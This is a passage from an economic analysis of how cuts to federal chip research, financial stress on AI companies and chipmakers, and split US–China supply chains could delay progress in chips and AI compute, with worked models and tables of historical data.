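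A cut at that earlier stage might still have delayed the technology without stopping it, since NTT and European laboratories were working on it too. Companies are probably better at rescuing research that is ten or twenty years from a product than research whose use nobody can yet see. The 60-cent figure therefore applies better to late-stage chip research than to the early work NSF funds.

### What the public cut removes

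The loss of chip research comes from a short multiplication:

lost share of effort = federal share of research × 25 percent × total research lost per federal dollar cut

The federal share is the hardest part to estimate. Around 2018, US agencies spent about $1.7 billion a year on semiconductor research itself and roughly $4 billion more on related work in materials, engineering and computing. In 2024 prices, the total is $2 billion to $7 billion, depending on how much of the related work is counted. This excludes the CHIPS Act's research money, which was meant to be temporary. Companies and governments worldwide spend very roughly $100 billion a year on chip research, so the federal share is roughly 2 to 7 percent.

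| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal share of the world's chip research | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Share lost before anyone responds | 0.5% | 1% | 1.75% |
| Total research lost per dollar cut | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| **Lost research effort** | **0.3%** | **1%** | **2.1%** |

Using the result of Moretti and colleagues in the third row would be a mistake. American chip companies spend about $60 billion a year on research. The result implies that a 25 percent cut in federal funding, a public loss of $0.5 billion to $1.75 billion, would make these companies drop about $8 billion of their own research. That seems far too much for an industry that pays for nearly all its research itself.

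The table may understate the damage, because it counts a dollar for university physics the same as a dollar for Nvidia's next product. Martinez suggests that the returns to government-funded innovation could be twice those of fully private innovation. Counting each federal dollar twice raises the high estimate to about 3.6 percent. For public computing research alone, the worldwide loss would be 5 to 10 percent after the same adjustment for private money. Research furthest from products would lose the most, but this is hard to see in a total made up mostly of company budgets.

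AI software would lose less money directly. A quarter of NSF's AI research funding in 2025 was about $240 million, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. Having fewer people with doctorates to hire would hurt AI companies more, but only after several years.

The delay before the losses appear depends on the measure. The publication lag below comes from Babina and colleagues, and the other lags come from Fieldhouse and Mertens. The dates assume the cut starts in 2027.

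| What falls | Years after the cut | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from affected groups | 2–3 | 2029–2030 |
| Number of working researchers | 3–8 | 2030–2035 |
| New science and engineering doctorates | From 7 or 8, with the largest effect around 10 | From 2034 or 2035 |
| Economically valuable patents | 7–13 | 2034–2040 |
| Business productivity | 8–15 | 2035–2042 |

Fieldhouse and Mertens measure delays from when Congress passes a budget. In their data, research spending barely changes for the first 18 months and peaks after about six years. The public cut lowers spending at once, so its later effects could arrive a year or two sooner than the table suggests. The loss would then begin to affect chips on sale around 2034, give or take a couple of years. It would take longer to affect anything that needs a new kind of manufacturing machine, perhaps until the late 2040s if that machine takes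 as long to develop as extreme ultraviolet lithography did.

All these lags come from decades when people did the research. AI may shorten the laboratory work considerably, but students would still need years to finish a doctorate, and engineers would still have to build a factory and get it working. Recovery would be delayed too, so if Congress restored the full budget in 2037, the losses from the last years of reduced funding would still be reaching industry around 2050.

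## Estimating how chip progress slows when research effort falls

The public cut would remove about 1 percent of the world's research effort on chips. To estimate how much that would slow chip progress, we need to know how much improvement a given amount of research produces. The longest record comes from Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. From the 1970s, the doubling took about two years.

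### How much research a doubling takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the research effort behind that steady pace. They added up research spending since the early 1970s at Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Samsung and more than two dozen other chip and equipment makers. If a company also made other products, they used its patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors. They then divided total spending by the earnings of highly educated workers to get an approximate number of researchers.

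By 2014, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling on schedule. Research productivity, meaning density growth per researcher, therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its original level. It declined by about 6.8 percent a year, halving every ten years.

The measure is flawed because it includes some researchers who worked on making chips use less power or fail less often, rather than on increasing density, and it leaves out university research. But these flaws would have to be enormous to account for an 18-fold rise.

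### The idea-production equation

Economists describe this pattern with an idea-production equation:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip compared with today. S is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that converts effort into growth.

The power λ (lambda) describes how the growth rate responds when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers initially doubles the growth rate if λ is one, but raises it by less if λ is below one, perhaps because rival teams repeat one another's work.

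The power β (beta) describes how past progress affects new research. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation for chips in a model of AI and the economy. A positive β means that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, which the paper calls "fishing out". A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.2 for Moore's law, assuming λ is one. This means that once chips are ten times better, each researcher adds about 37 percent less to the growth rate.

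The equation also gives the long-run growth rate. Growth stays steady only if S^λ and A^β rise at the same pace. The first rises at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the second at β times the growth rate of the technology, so:

long-run growth of A = λ × growth of effort ÷ β

If research effort grows 7 percent a year, the equation gives chip progress of 7 ÷ 0.2, or 35 percent a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so it equals a gain of about 42 percent each year, or a doubling every two years. That matches Moore's law, but the match doesn't confirm the equation, because Bloom and colleagues calculated β, the 0.2, from the ratio of these two growth rates.

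Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, whatever its level. If the industry permanently lost half its researchers but then increased their number at the old rate, growth would drop at first and then climb back towards 35 percent. If research effort stopped growing, growth would fall to 21 percent after ten years and 15 percent after twenty.

### Three cuts worked through

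When λ is one, the equation has a simple solution. Call the amount of research the industry does in one year, at today's level of effort, a research-year. If the industry has completed R research-years since today, then:

A = (1 + 0.07 × R)^5

The 0.07 is β times the initial growth rate (0.2 × 0.35), and the 5 is one divided by β.

Without cuts, research effort growing 7 percent a year would supply 14.5 research-years over the next decade, enough to make chips 33 times better. Any cut would delay that improvement by the extra time the industry needs to complete 14.5 research-years.

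A ten-year freeze on the growth of chip research effort supplies 10 years' worth of research at the frozen level, 31 percent less than the normal 14.5. Making up the missing 4.5 years' worth takes only another 3.9 years, because effort has started growing again.

If effort halves permanently but keeps growing 7 percent a year, the industry takes 15.8 years to complete 14.5 research-years instead of 10, a delay of 5.8 years. In the long run the delay approaches 9.9 years, which is how long effort growing at 7 percent a year takes to double.

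In the third case, effort falls 25 percent for four years and then returns to its normal path. The industry loses about 1.15 research-years of work. By the tenth year it is doing two research-years of work every year, so it makes up the loss in about 0.6 years.

The table gives the delay in years for gains that would normally take 5, 10 or 20 years.

| | 6-fold gain (normally 5 years) | 33-fold gain (normally 10 years) | 1,100-fold gain (normally 20 years) | Long run |
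|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-research freeze | 1.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Effort halves permanently, then grows | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 25% cut for four years, then full recovery | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The freeze does less harm than the halving over the first decade because its losses build up slowly, but the two end up doing almost the same harm.

The public cut has little effect on chip progress. Losing 1 percent of research effort for ten years delays the 33-fold gain by less than a month, and losing 2.1 percent, the high estimate, delays it by less than two months.

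The formula has no lag between research and products, so time should be counted from when the lost research starts to affect the chips on sale. That could be years after a cut to public research, but would be much sooner if a company cancelled a chip two years from launch.

### Whether the effects of a temporary cut last

The delay from the four-year cut shrinks because the formula treats lost research as postponed. The ideas nobody found during the cut are still there and are easier to find than the ones the industry would otherwise have been pursuing, so when effort recovers, chips improve slightly faster than normal, at about 37 percent a year instead of 35. The industry is also growing, so the 1.15 research-years lost make up a shrinking share of a year's work.

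This assumes that researchers are interchangeable and that nobody forgets anything. In practice, it may take years to assemble a team that knows how to coat an extreme ultraviolet mirror. If its members take jobs elsewhere, new funding won't immediately restore their knowledge, since much of it was never written down.

Babina and colleagues found that university researchers affected by temporary cuts still had less federal funding after their programmes recovered. Other researchers may have done the work instead, so this doesn't measure the effort lost across a whole field.

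American shipyards in the Second World War also provide evidence of how quickly production knowledge fades. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that a yard that stopped building ships would lose most of what it had learned from the work within a year. Peter Thompson reanalysed the shipyards in 2007 and found that the knowledge faded much more slowly. Chip engineers write down more than welders do, but their work also depends on thousands of small adjustments that are hard to describe.

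The formula can also include a permanent loss. If effort returns to only 95 percent of its normal path after the four-year cut, a fifth of the lost capacity never comes back, and the delay to the 33-fold gain rises from 0.6 to 0.8 years. More importantly, the delay then settles at about 0.7 years instead of fading away. Nobody has measured this fraction for chip research, so the 95 percent is only an illustration.

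### AI chips and transistor density

AI companies care about how much calculation a dollar buys, and that depends on more than transistors. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, according to Epoch AI, as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips. Both use closely related versions of the same TSMC manufacturing process, so a new generation of manufacturing can't explain the jump.

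In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) trace where such gains came from. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI calculation. The researchers collected specifications for 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, with release prices where they could find them, and fitted a growth trend to each measure.

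A large gain came from chip design. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers, which is the main operation in a neural network. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions in each tick of the chip's clock, while an ordinary core did one. Together with circuits for shorter numbers, added a year earlier, Tensor Cores raised performance on those numbers about tenfold.

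Packaging helped too. Chip-printing machines can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's largest chips had nearly reached that limit. Blackwell exceeds that limit by joining separate pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip. High-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia adopted in 2016, more than doubled how fast its best chips could fetch data.

Number formats are the third source. A chip can store each number with 32 binary digits (bits), or with 16, 8 or even 4. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and neural networks tolerate the lost precision surprisingly well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that between 2019 and March 2025, performance per dollar of hardware grew 36 percent a year when measured with 16-bit numbers and 51 percent a year when measured with whichever format ran fastest. Shorter formats therefore supplied about a quarter of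 the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Performance per dollar | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold, adjusted for format (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| AI supercomputers, fastest format (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2019–March 2025 | 51% |
| AI supercomputers, 16-bit (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2019–March 2025 | 36% |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 41% |
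| Nvidia data-centre chips, 32-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, memory bandwidth (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 8% |

Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it uses, so switching from 16 bits to 8 doesn't by itself count as progress. If Epoch hadn't adjusted for inflation, its figure would be 45 percent, fairly close to the 41 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found using unadjusted prices.

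Their figure of 41 percent a year is almost the same as the 42 percent in the worked examples, so 35 percent, compounded continuously, is a reasonable starting rate for AI chips too, although the match is partly luck. Over 18 years, these trends imply that calculation per dollar rose about 470-fold, while memory bandwidth per dollar rose only about 4-fold. The calculation figures all use the maximum speed on the specification sheet. An AI system that spends much of its time waiting for data has gained much less than 41 percent a year.

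Some past gains can't be repeated. A number format needs at least one bit, so 4-bit formats can be halved only twice more, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that gains from shorter formats will continue. Nvidia has also made room for AI circuits by removing circuits that scientists use for very precise calculations, and it can remove those only once.

Price cuts also count as gains in Epoch's figures. Nvidia's H100 chip sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so the same chip was about 25 percent better value after adjusting for inflation.

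If the easy gains run out, chip progress will slow even with research fully funded. *GATE* accounts for this by adding a ceiling on chip improvement to its equation. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the possible improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, that engineers have already achieved. If chips could get at most 10,000 times better, growth would halve once they were 100 times better, because 100 is halfway to 10,000 in powers of ten. A forecaster who leaves out the ceiling may blame a funding cut for a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

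### Rising costs and a range for the delays

The worked examples use the 7 percent annual growth in research effort that accompanied Moore's law. The effort behind AI chips may be growing faster. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the Volta generation of 2017 cost about $3 billion to develop and that Blackwell, launched in 2024, cost about $10 billion, an increase of 19 percent a year, or perhaps 14 percent after allowing for higher pay. Both cost figures are round numbers that Huang gave while promoting the products, and by 2024 Nvidia was designing more of the equipment around its chips.

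Estimates for chip design in general also show rising costs. The consultancy IBS put the cost of designing an advanced chip at about $50 million for the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2011, and about $540 million for the 5-nanometre generation of 2020. Many engineers think such figures are too high because companies reuse large parts of old designs, but a steep rise is hard to dispute.

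Release prices are weaker evidence because they cover memory, manufacturing and profit as well as research. The price of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose 14.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

If research effort would otherwise have grown faster, a freeze reduces chip progress more, because the industry gives up more growth. Faster growth shrinks the loss from a one-time halving over ten years, though, because effort recovers from the cut sooner.

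The value of λ matters even more. Setting it to one assumes that halving the number of researchers halves growth. If companies and countries often duplicate one another's research, some of the work lost to a cut would be redundant, and λ should be below one. On the other hand, the study of NIH grants suggests that a funder can't count on cutting only the least useful projects.

Each row of this table uses a β that keeps normal growth at 35 percent. The figures are years of delay in reaching the 33-fold gain.

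| Growth of effort | λ | Chip-research freeze | Permanent halving | 25% cut for four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 7% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 7% | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The freeze could therefore delay chip progress by about one year to more than five. The basic estimate of 3.9 years is usable but probably somewhat high, since at least some research on chips must be duplicated. The four-year cut causes a delay of less than a year in every row, so its effect is small unless the industry loses teams it can't rebuild.

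### Learning from production

In a rival explanation, research matters much less. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. This pattern, now called Wright's law, appears in many industries. One possible reason is that people find better ways to make something by making a lot of it.

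Wright's law has almost the same form as the formula used for the three cuts, except that progress depends on all the units made so far instead of all the research done so far.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, including transistors and computer memory. They fitted several laws to the early years of each record and checked how well each law predicted the later years. Wright's law predicted best, but a version of Moore's law in which costs fall by the same percentage every year did nearly as well.

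The two laws were hard to separate because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. When production and performance both rise at steady rates, production and time predict performance equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used data on 51 products and technologies and showed that the two laws give identical forecasts when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Researchers could distinguish the laws only if production swung widely.

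It is also hard to tell how much of Moore's law is due to research. Research effort and production both rose over time for more than 40 years, so the record doesn't show whether effort, production or time mattered most. The record also doesn't include a long worldwide cut in chip research. If progress depended only on time, the freeze would cause no delay.

Computing power sold has recently grown 2.5× per year and AI chips' performance per dollar 1.49×. Under Wright's law, this roughly means that each doubling of the total computing power ever sold goes with about 35 percent more performance per dollar. If annual sales stayed at today's level for ten years, the total would rise about tenfold and performance per dollar would rise only 2.7-fold, compared with 54-fold on the current trend. If research stopped growing but sales kept rising at the old rate, Wright's law would predict no delay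 in chip progress.

This calculation is partly circular, however, because better chips themselves increase the amount of computing power sold. It also predicted poorly in the one recent period when sales growth changed sharply. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold grew roughly 6× per year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Wright's law, with the 35 percent figure, would have predicted that performance per dollar would roughly double that year. Instead, performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, and the big improvement came after sales growth had slowed. Wright's law could still hold if lessons from production take a year or two to reach new chips, or if Nvidia kept prices high during the shortage. The period is too short to show whether it does.

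There are more general reasons to doubt that production causes all the improvement linked to it. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower costs may cause higher production, because cheaper products sell more. They also cite Sinclair and co-authors, who argued that experience leads companies to expect higher future sales, which gives them a reason to do more research. If so, Wright's law partly reflects the effect of research spending. Other work they cite found that some technologies improved substantially when companies had hardly begun to produce them. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is an example.

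Still, chipmakers do learn from production. When TSMC starts a new process, many of the chips are faulty, and engineers lower the share of faulty chips by making more and studying the failures. That learning would continue during a research freeze as long as customers kept buying.

For the chip-research freeze, Wright's law is a reason to choose a figure below 3.9 years, especially if AI companies keep buying more chips. If customers cut their orders, it is a reason to choose a higher one, because the industry loses production experience as well as research money. Adding a delay calculated from lower sales to one calculated from lower research would count some of the same loss twice, since chip companies pay for most of their research out of sales.

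## Judging how financial stress reduces private research

Chip makers depend on sales to fund their research, and AI companies depend on investors. A recession, a fall in share prices or a disappointing year for AI could therefore reduce private research even if the research were as promising as before. The size of the cut depends on which companies run short of money and which spending they choose to protect.

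### Why research is hard to finance and costly to cut

A company can borrow against a factory it wants to build because the lender can sell the factory if the company fails, but failed research leaves little to sell. In *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, a survey of the economic literature, Hall and Lerner (2009) report that half or more of research spending usually goes on pay for scientists and engineers, and that part of what those people learn exists only in their heads. A loan also requires regular interest payments, while a research project may earn nothing for years.

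Shareholders don't ask for collateral, but they demand a higher return to cover the risk of backing a bad idea, because the inventor usually knows better than they do whether it will work. The company could reassure them by explaining the idea in detail, but then competitors could copy it. Companies therefore prefer to pay for research from their own profits, while young companies without profits mostly sell shares.

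Companies also lose knowledge when they fire researchers, so they try to keep research spending steady, often by saving cash in good years. Hall and Lerner cite evidence that American firms relied heavily on such savings during the boom and bust in share prices between 1998 and 2002. A short period of financial stress may therefore barely reduce research budgets, while a longer one uses up the savings. Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new companies pay more for capital, but that the evidence for large ones is mixed.

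### Companies that ran short of credit

A recession reduces both a company's funding and its prospects, so a fall in research spending doesn't prove that a shortage of funding caused it. To separate the two effects, economists compare companies that face the same recession but have different finances.

In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. They treated a firm as short of credit if it had failed to pay its trade creditors, because French banks can look up such failures and become reluctant to lend. Firms with easy access to credit invested more in research during slumps, perhaps because engineers are less busy when sales are slow. Firms short of credit cut research sharply in slumps and didn't raise it by as much in recoveries, but only in industries that depend on outside finance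 or own few physical assets. Repeated slumps would therefore leave these firms further and further behind.

*Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) studies the 2008 financial crisis using confidential US census data that separate research from product development. It compares public companies by their refinancing needs, measured as the long-term debt due in 2008 relative to cash. The companies had taken on this debt earlier, so the amount due that year was largely a matter of luck. A company with refinancing needs one standard deviation above average cut its domestic research and development by about 8 percent more than an average company.

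Nearly all of the reduction came from basic and applied research, while spending on development hardly changed. About two thirds of the reduction was in labour costs. The companies didn't make up the lost spending the next year, and over the following three to five years they produced fewer patents, weighted by citations, than similar companies with less debt to refinance.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that companies cut development when their technological rivals were short of money, which suggests the companies had been spending partly to keep up with those rivals. AI companies compete at least as closely. If one of them ran short of money, it would probably keep funding its next model and drop work that might lead to a better kind of model in five years, so its product releases could look normal for a year or two after the cut.

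### The research boom of the 1990s

Credit matters less to young technology companies, which borrow little. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) studied American high-tech companies between 1990 and 2004, including makers of computers, electronic components and software. It counted a company as young for its first 15 years in a database of listed companies. Profits and share sales strongly affected research at young companies, but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s research boom.

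Investors may have bought shares because the companies' prospects had improved, and better prospects may also have led the companies to do more research. Brown and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and year, which removes the effect of changes in prospects that a whole industry shared. Young companies might still have had more to gain from the internet than mature ones, so the finding probably overstates the effect of money somewhat.

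The bust followed a similar pattern. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) reports that research at companies that had joined the stock market since 1970 rose and fell around 2000 with the money they raised by selling shares, while research at older companies changed little. By then the newer companies did more than half of the research in five of the six industries studied.

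In *Equity Financing and Innovation*, Martinsson (2009) repeated the test on about 700 European companies. Newly listed British companies behaved much like young American ones. In continental Europe, new companies also sold many more shares during the boom, but these sales had no clear effect on their research. A share-price crash therefore seems most dangerous where research companies rely on the stock market, as they do in the United States.

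Even so, the effect on national research was small. Total US research and development fell in 2002, the first decline in almost 50 years, according to *Chapter 4* of the National Science Foundation's statistical report on science and engineering, but growth sped up again in 2003 and 2004.

### Start-ups in recessions and in the Great Depression

Venture capital firms invest in companies too young to sell shares to the public. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), Howell, Lerner and colleagues matched these investments to 2.68 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of investments in early-stage companies fell by about 30 percent, and the amount invested fell by 39 percent. The number of later-stage investments didn't change measurably.

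The work also became less ambitious. In normal times, patents from early-stage start-ups were about three times as likely as other patents to be among the most cited 1 percent, but in recessions they were only about twice as likely. Individual start-ups were no less inventive than before, but investors seem to have put their money into safer new companies and kept some back for the ones they already owned. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession escaped most of the decline, which supports Howell and colleagues' view that the supply of money mattered more than a lack of good ideas.

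In the chip industry, a downturn would therefore do the most harm to start-ups working on new kinds of processor, memory or light source. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble late-stage companies, though no late-stage company in the data needed nearly as much money.

The Great Depression, the most severe case of financial stress, reduced private research less than one might expect. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas showed in 2014 that companies with research laboratories in counties where many banks had failed produced fewer and less important patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The total effect was limited because many of the most research-intensive companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

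Independent inventors had no such protection. *Crisis Innovation* compares places hit harder and less hard by the Depression and finds a sudden, lasting fall in independent inventors' patenting. Many of these inventors moved into companies, though, where they eventually produced more influential patents, and the total number of later citations didn't fall. A researcher who loses a job at an AI start-up may likewise soon find one at Google. But if every AI company cut back at once, fewer would be hiring.

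### What chip makers did in past downturns

Chip makers have often faced financial stress because their sales swing more than those of most industries. This table, based on the companies' annual reports, compares changes in sales and research spending.

| Company | Period | Sales | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2000 to 2001 | −21% | −3% |
| Intel | 2008 to 2009 | −7% | −1% |
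| ASML | 2008 to 2009 | −46% | about −10% |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2008 to year to January 2010 | −19% | +31% |
| Micron (memory) | Year to August 2022 to year to August 2023 | −49% | 0% |
| Intel | 2022 to 2025 | −16% | −21% |

Companies made most of their cuts in capital spending. Intel reduced its capital spending from $7.3 billion in 2001 to $3.7 billion in 2003, while increasing its research budget. A chip takes years to design, so a company that stops designing in a slump has nothing new to sell when customers return. ASML kept working on extreme ultraviolet machines in 2009, although it sold barely half as much equipment as the year before.

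Intel's recent cuts are different. The company lost customers to AMD and TSMC and missed most of the demand for AI chips while it was spending heavily on new factories, so its managers couldn't expect sales to bounce back. Intel reduced research spending from $17.5 billion in 2022 to about $13.8 billion in 2025. In July 2025 it planned to finish the year with about 75,000 core employees, roughly a quarter fewer than a year earlier. It also warned that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next-generation manufacturing process, if no large outside customer signed up. (Some of the reduction came from selling control of Altera, a maker of reprogrammable chips, whose research continued under a new owner.)

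AMD halved its research spending between 2008 and 2015, partly because it had given up its factories, but still developed the Zen processors with which it won customers from Intel after 2017. It could rely on TSMC and others to improve the manufacturing process. If TSMC cut its research spending, its customers would have few alternatives.

In an ordinary recession, the main chip makers would probably keep their research budgets flat for a year or two. That is much milder than the ten-year freeze on chip research, which would require companies to expect weak sales for a decade, rather than for a few years as Intel did.

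### AI companies' finances in late 2026

OpenAI is financially weaker than any of the big chip makers. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.10 for each dollar of revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, but Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

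If investors stopped funding OpenAI's losses now, the company would have to cut its costs by about 40 percent to break even, from $21 billion a quarter to its revenue of $12.5 billion. It would have to cut research by a larger percentage, because it needs computers and staff to serve the customers who bring in the revenue. If serving customers and running the business took 60 percent of revenue (an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't publish a full breakdown), research spending would have to fall by 63 percent, from about $13.5 billion a quarter to $5 billion. OpenAI's cash reserves would delay the cut, and faster revenue growth would make it smaller.

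The large technology companies can pay for much more from their own profits, but they are also spending much more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is about $740 billion, 80 percent more than the four companies spent in 2025. They and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI.

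Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. They must cover the difference from savings, share sales or debt. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised about $27 billion more, mostly debt, through a joint venture that owns a data centre in Louisiana.

Lenders can finance AI research more easily than most research because so much of its cost is computing equipment, which they can seize and rent to someone else. But chips are poor collateral for a long loan. At the current rate of improvement, new chips in four years will offer about five times as much calculation per dollar, and today's chips will be worth perhaps a fifth of their original price. Debt also makes a downturn more dangerous, because a company must pay interest before it pays researchers. Hall and Lerner cite a 1994 study in which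 research-intensive companies with a lot of debt suffered more than other companies in industry downturns.

### What AI companies would cut first

The quickest savings come from projects that haven't started. A company can postpone a new data centre within weeks without losing any knowledge. Cancelling one that is half built saves less, because the owner has already paid for much of it and may have signed long contracts for chips and power. This table gives rough estimates of how soon each kind of cut would show.

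| What a company cuts | How soon it saves money | When the loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres not yet begun | Within months | After about two years, when the computers fail to arrive |
| Chip orders | When existing orders run out, perhaps 6 to 12 months | About a year after the decision |
| Experiments | At once for short rentals, much later under long contracts | Within months, as fewer new methods |
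| Staff | Within months, after severance pay | Within a year, and for much longer if teams break up |
| Long-term research projects | At the next budget | After three to five years |

The effect of financial stress on experiments is hard to judge. An AI company that has promised to rent computers for five years can't save money by leaving them idle, but it can use them to serve more customers or let another company use them, if there is demand. Under mild stress, companies would move computers from research to paying customers. Under severe stress, demand for computing might fall so far that computing for research became cheap.

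New equipment arrives long after companies order it, so a funding crisis starting in January 2027 would hardly reduce installed compute before 2028. The compute slowdown could begin in January 2027 only if companies had already reduced their orders or moved computers from research to serving customers.

It is easier to work out how large a crisis would produce the compute slowdown. The next table shows how much computing power companies would have, compared with today, if spending on chips changed while performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year. Chips that wear out are not subtracted, and time is measured from when the change in spending starts to affect deliveries.

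| Yearly spending on AI chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the current rate | 2.5× | 6.3× | 16× |
| Stays flat | 1.9× | 3.2× | 5.2× |
| Falls by a third, then stays flat | 1.6× | 2.5× | 3.8× |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4× | 2.1× | 3.1× |
| Stops | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| *The compute slowdown, for comparison* | *1.6×* | *2.5×* | *4.0×* |

If research keeps its present share of computing, a lasting one-third fall in spending on AI chips would produce the compute slowdown. Intel's capital spending fell by more than a third after 2001, so a drop of this size wouldn't be unusual for the industry.

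### Whether AI investment would stop suddenly

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI matches the best human programmers by 2027. Some critics replied that the date depended on money that might run out. They thought that AI good enough to speed up its own development might arrive if the compute available in 2027 was enough, but might not arrive until the mid-2030s if it needed the compute planned for 2028.

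The argument starts with investors, who accept losses only because they expect profits later. Most of them don't think AI is about to replace human workers in general, so better models alone won't keep them investing. Large businesses can take more than nine months to buy new software, so even a big advance would take time to bring in revenue.

The sums are also large. One critic calculated that OpenAI's research spending, $4 billion in 2024, would reach $183 billion in 2028 if it grew 2.6× a year. That is more than the $155 billion that venture capital firms worldwide invested in business software in 2024. If one big AI company failed to raise money, lenders might stop lending to the others. Chip orders would then collapse, and Nvidia and its suppliers would lose the people and production experience they need to improve the next generation of chips.

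Other people, including some who worked on the scenario, expected a gentler slowdown. If AI were close to replacing programmers, it would already be bringing in a lot of revenue, and investors would have reason to keep funding it. A company whose losses come mostly from research can also reduce them by doing less research. It could not survive this if its rivals kept up their research, but rivals that were also unable to raise money would have to cut back too.

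The existing computers would also stay in use. A finished data centre costs so little to run that its owner would lose money by switching it off even if rents fell by 80 percent. If the owner went bankrupt, whoever bought the data centre would rent it out, so surviving AI companies could get compute cheaply. Companies such as Google and Meta, which own most of their computers, would gain less from low rents.

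Events since then have favoured the second group, at least on investors' patience. In 2025, one of the critics doubted that OpenAI could again raise as much as the $40 billion it had just arranged. OpenAI has recently been losing $11 billion a quarter, a rate at which $40 billion would last less than a year, so it has evidently found more money. But these losses also make it more dependent on investors than it was in 2025, and its revenue has been flat for the past two months.

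Fears that chip progress would collapse look exaggerated for the big suppliers. Nvidia spent about a tenth of its sales on research in the year to January 2025 and kept about three quarters of its sales after manufacturing costs. If its sales halved, the same margin would still leave nearly four times what it needs for research. The critics have a stronger case about chip start-ups and about AI companies, which resemble the young companies that Brown and colleagues studied.

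The table of chip spending suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If spending halved and stayed flat, a 2.5-fold increase in compute that was expected to take one year would take almost two and a half, and a sixteen-fold increase expected to take three years would take about seven. A gradual slowdown could therefore delay advanced AI by several years if it needs much more compute than companies have now. Spending would have to fall by about 90 percent and stay there to turn a one-year wait into more than five years, which seems unlikely while Google, Microsoft and Amazon have profitable businesses of their own. A fall of between a third and a half, lasting two or three years, is a more reasonable assumption for a severe funding crisis.

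## Estimating the cost of divided chip supply chains

When countries stop trading chips and chip-making equipment, progress can slow even if total research spending holds steady, because each side gets less from what it spends. The main case today is the United States and China. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and China is developing its own versions of both.

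### How division wastes research

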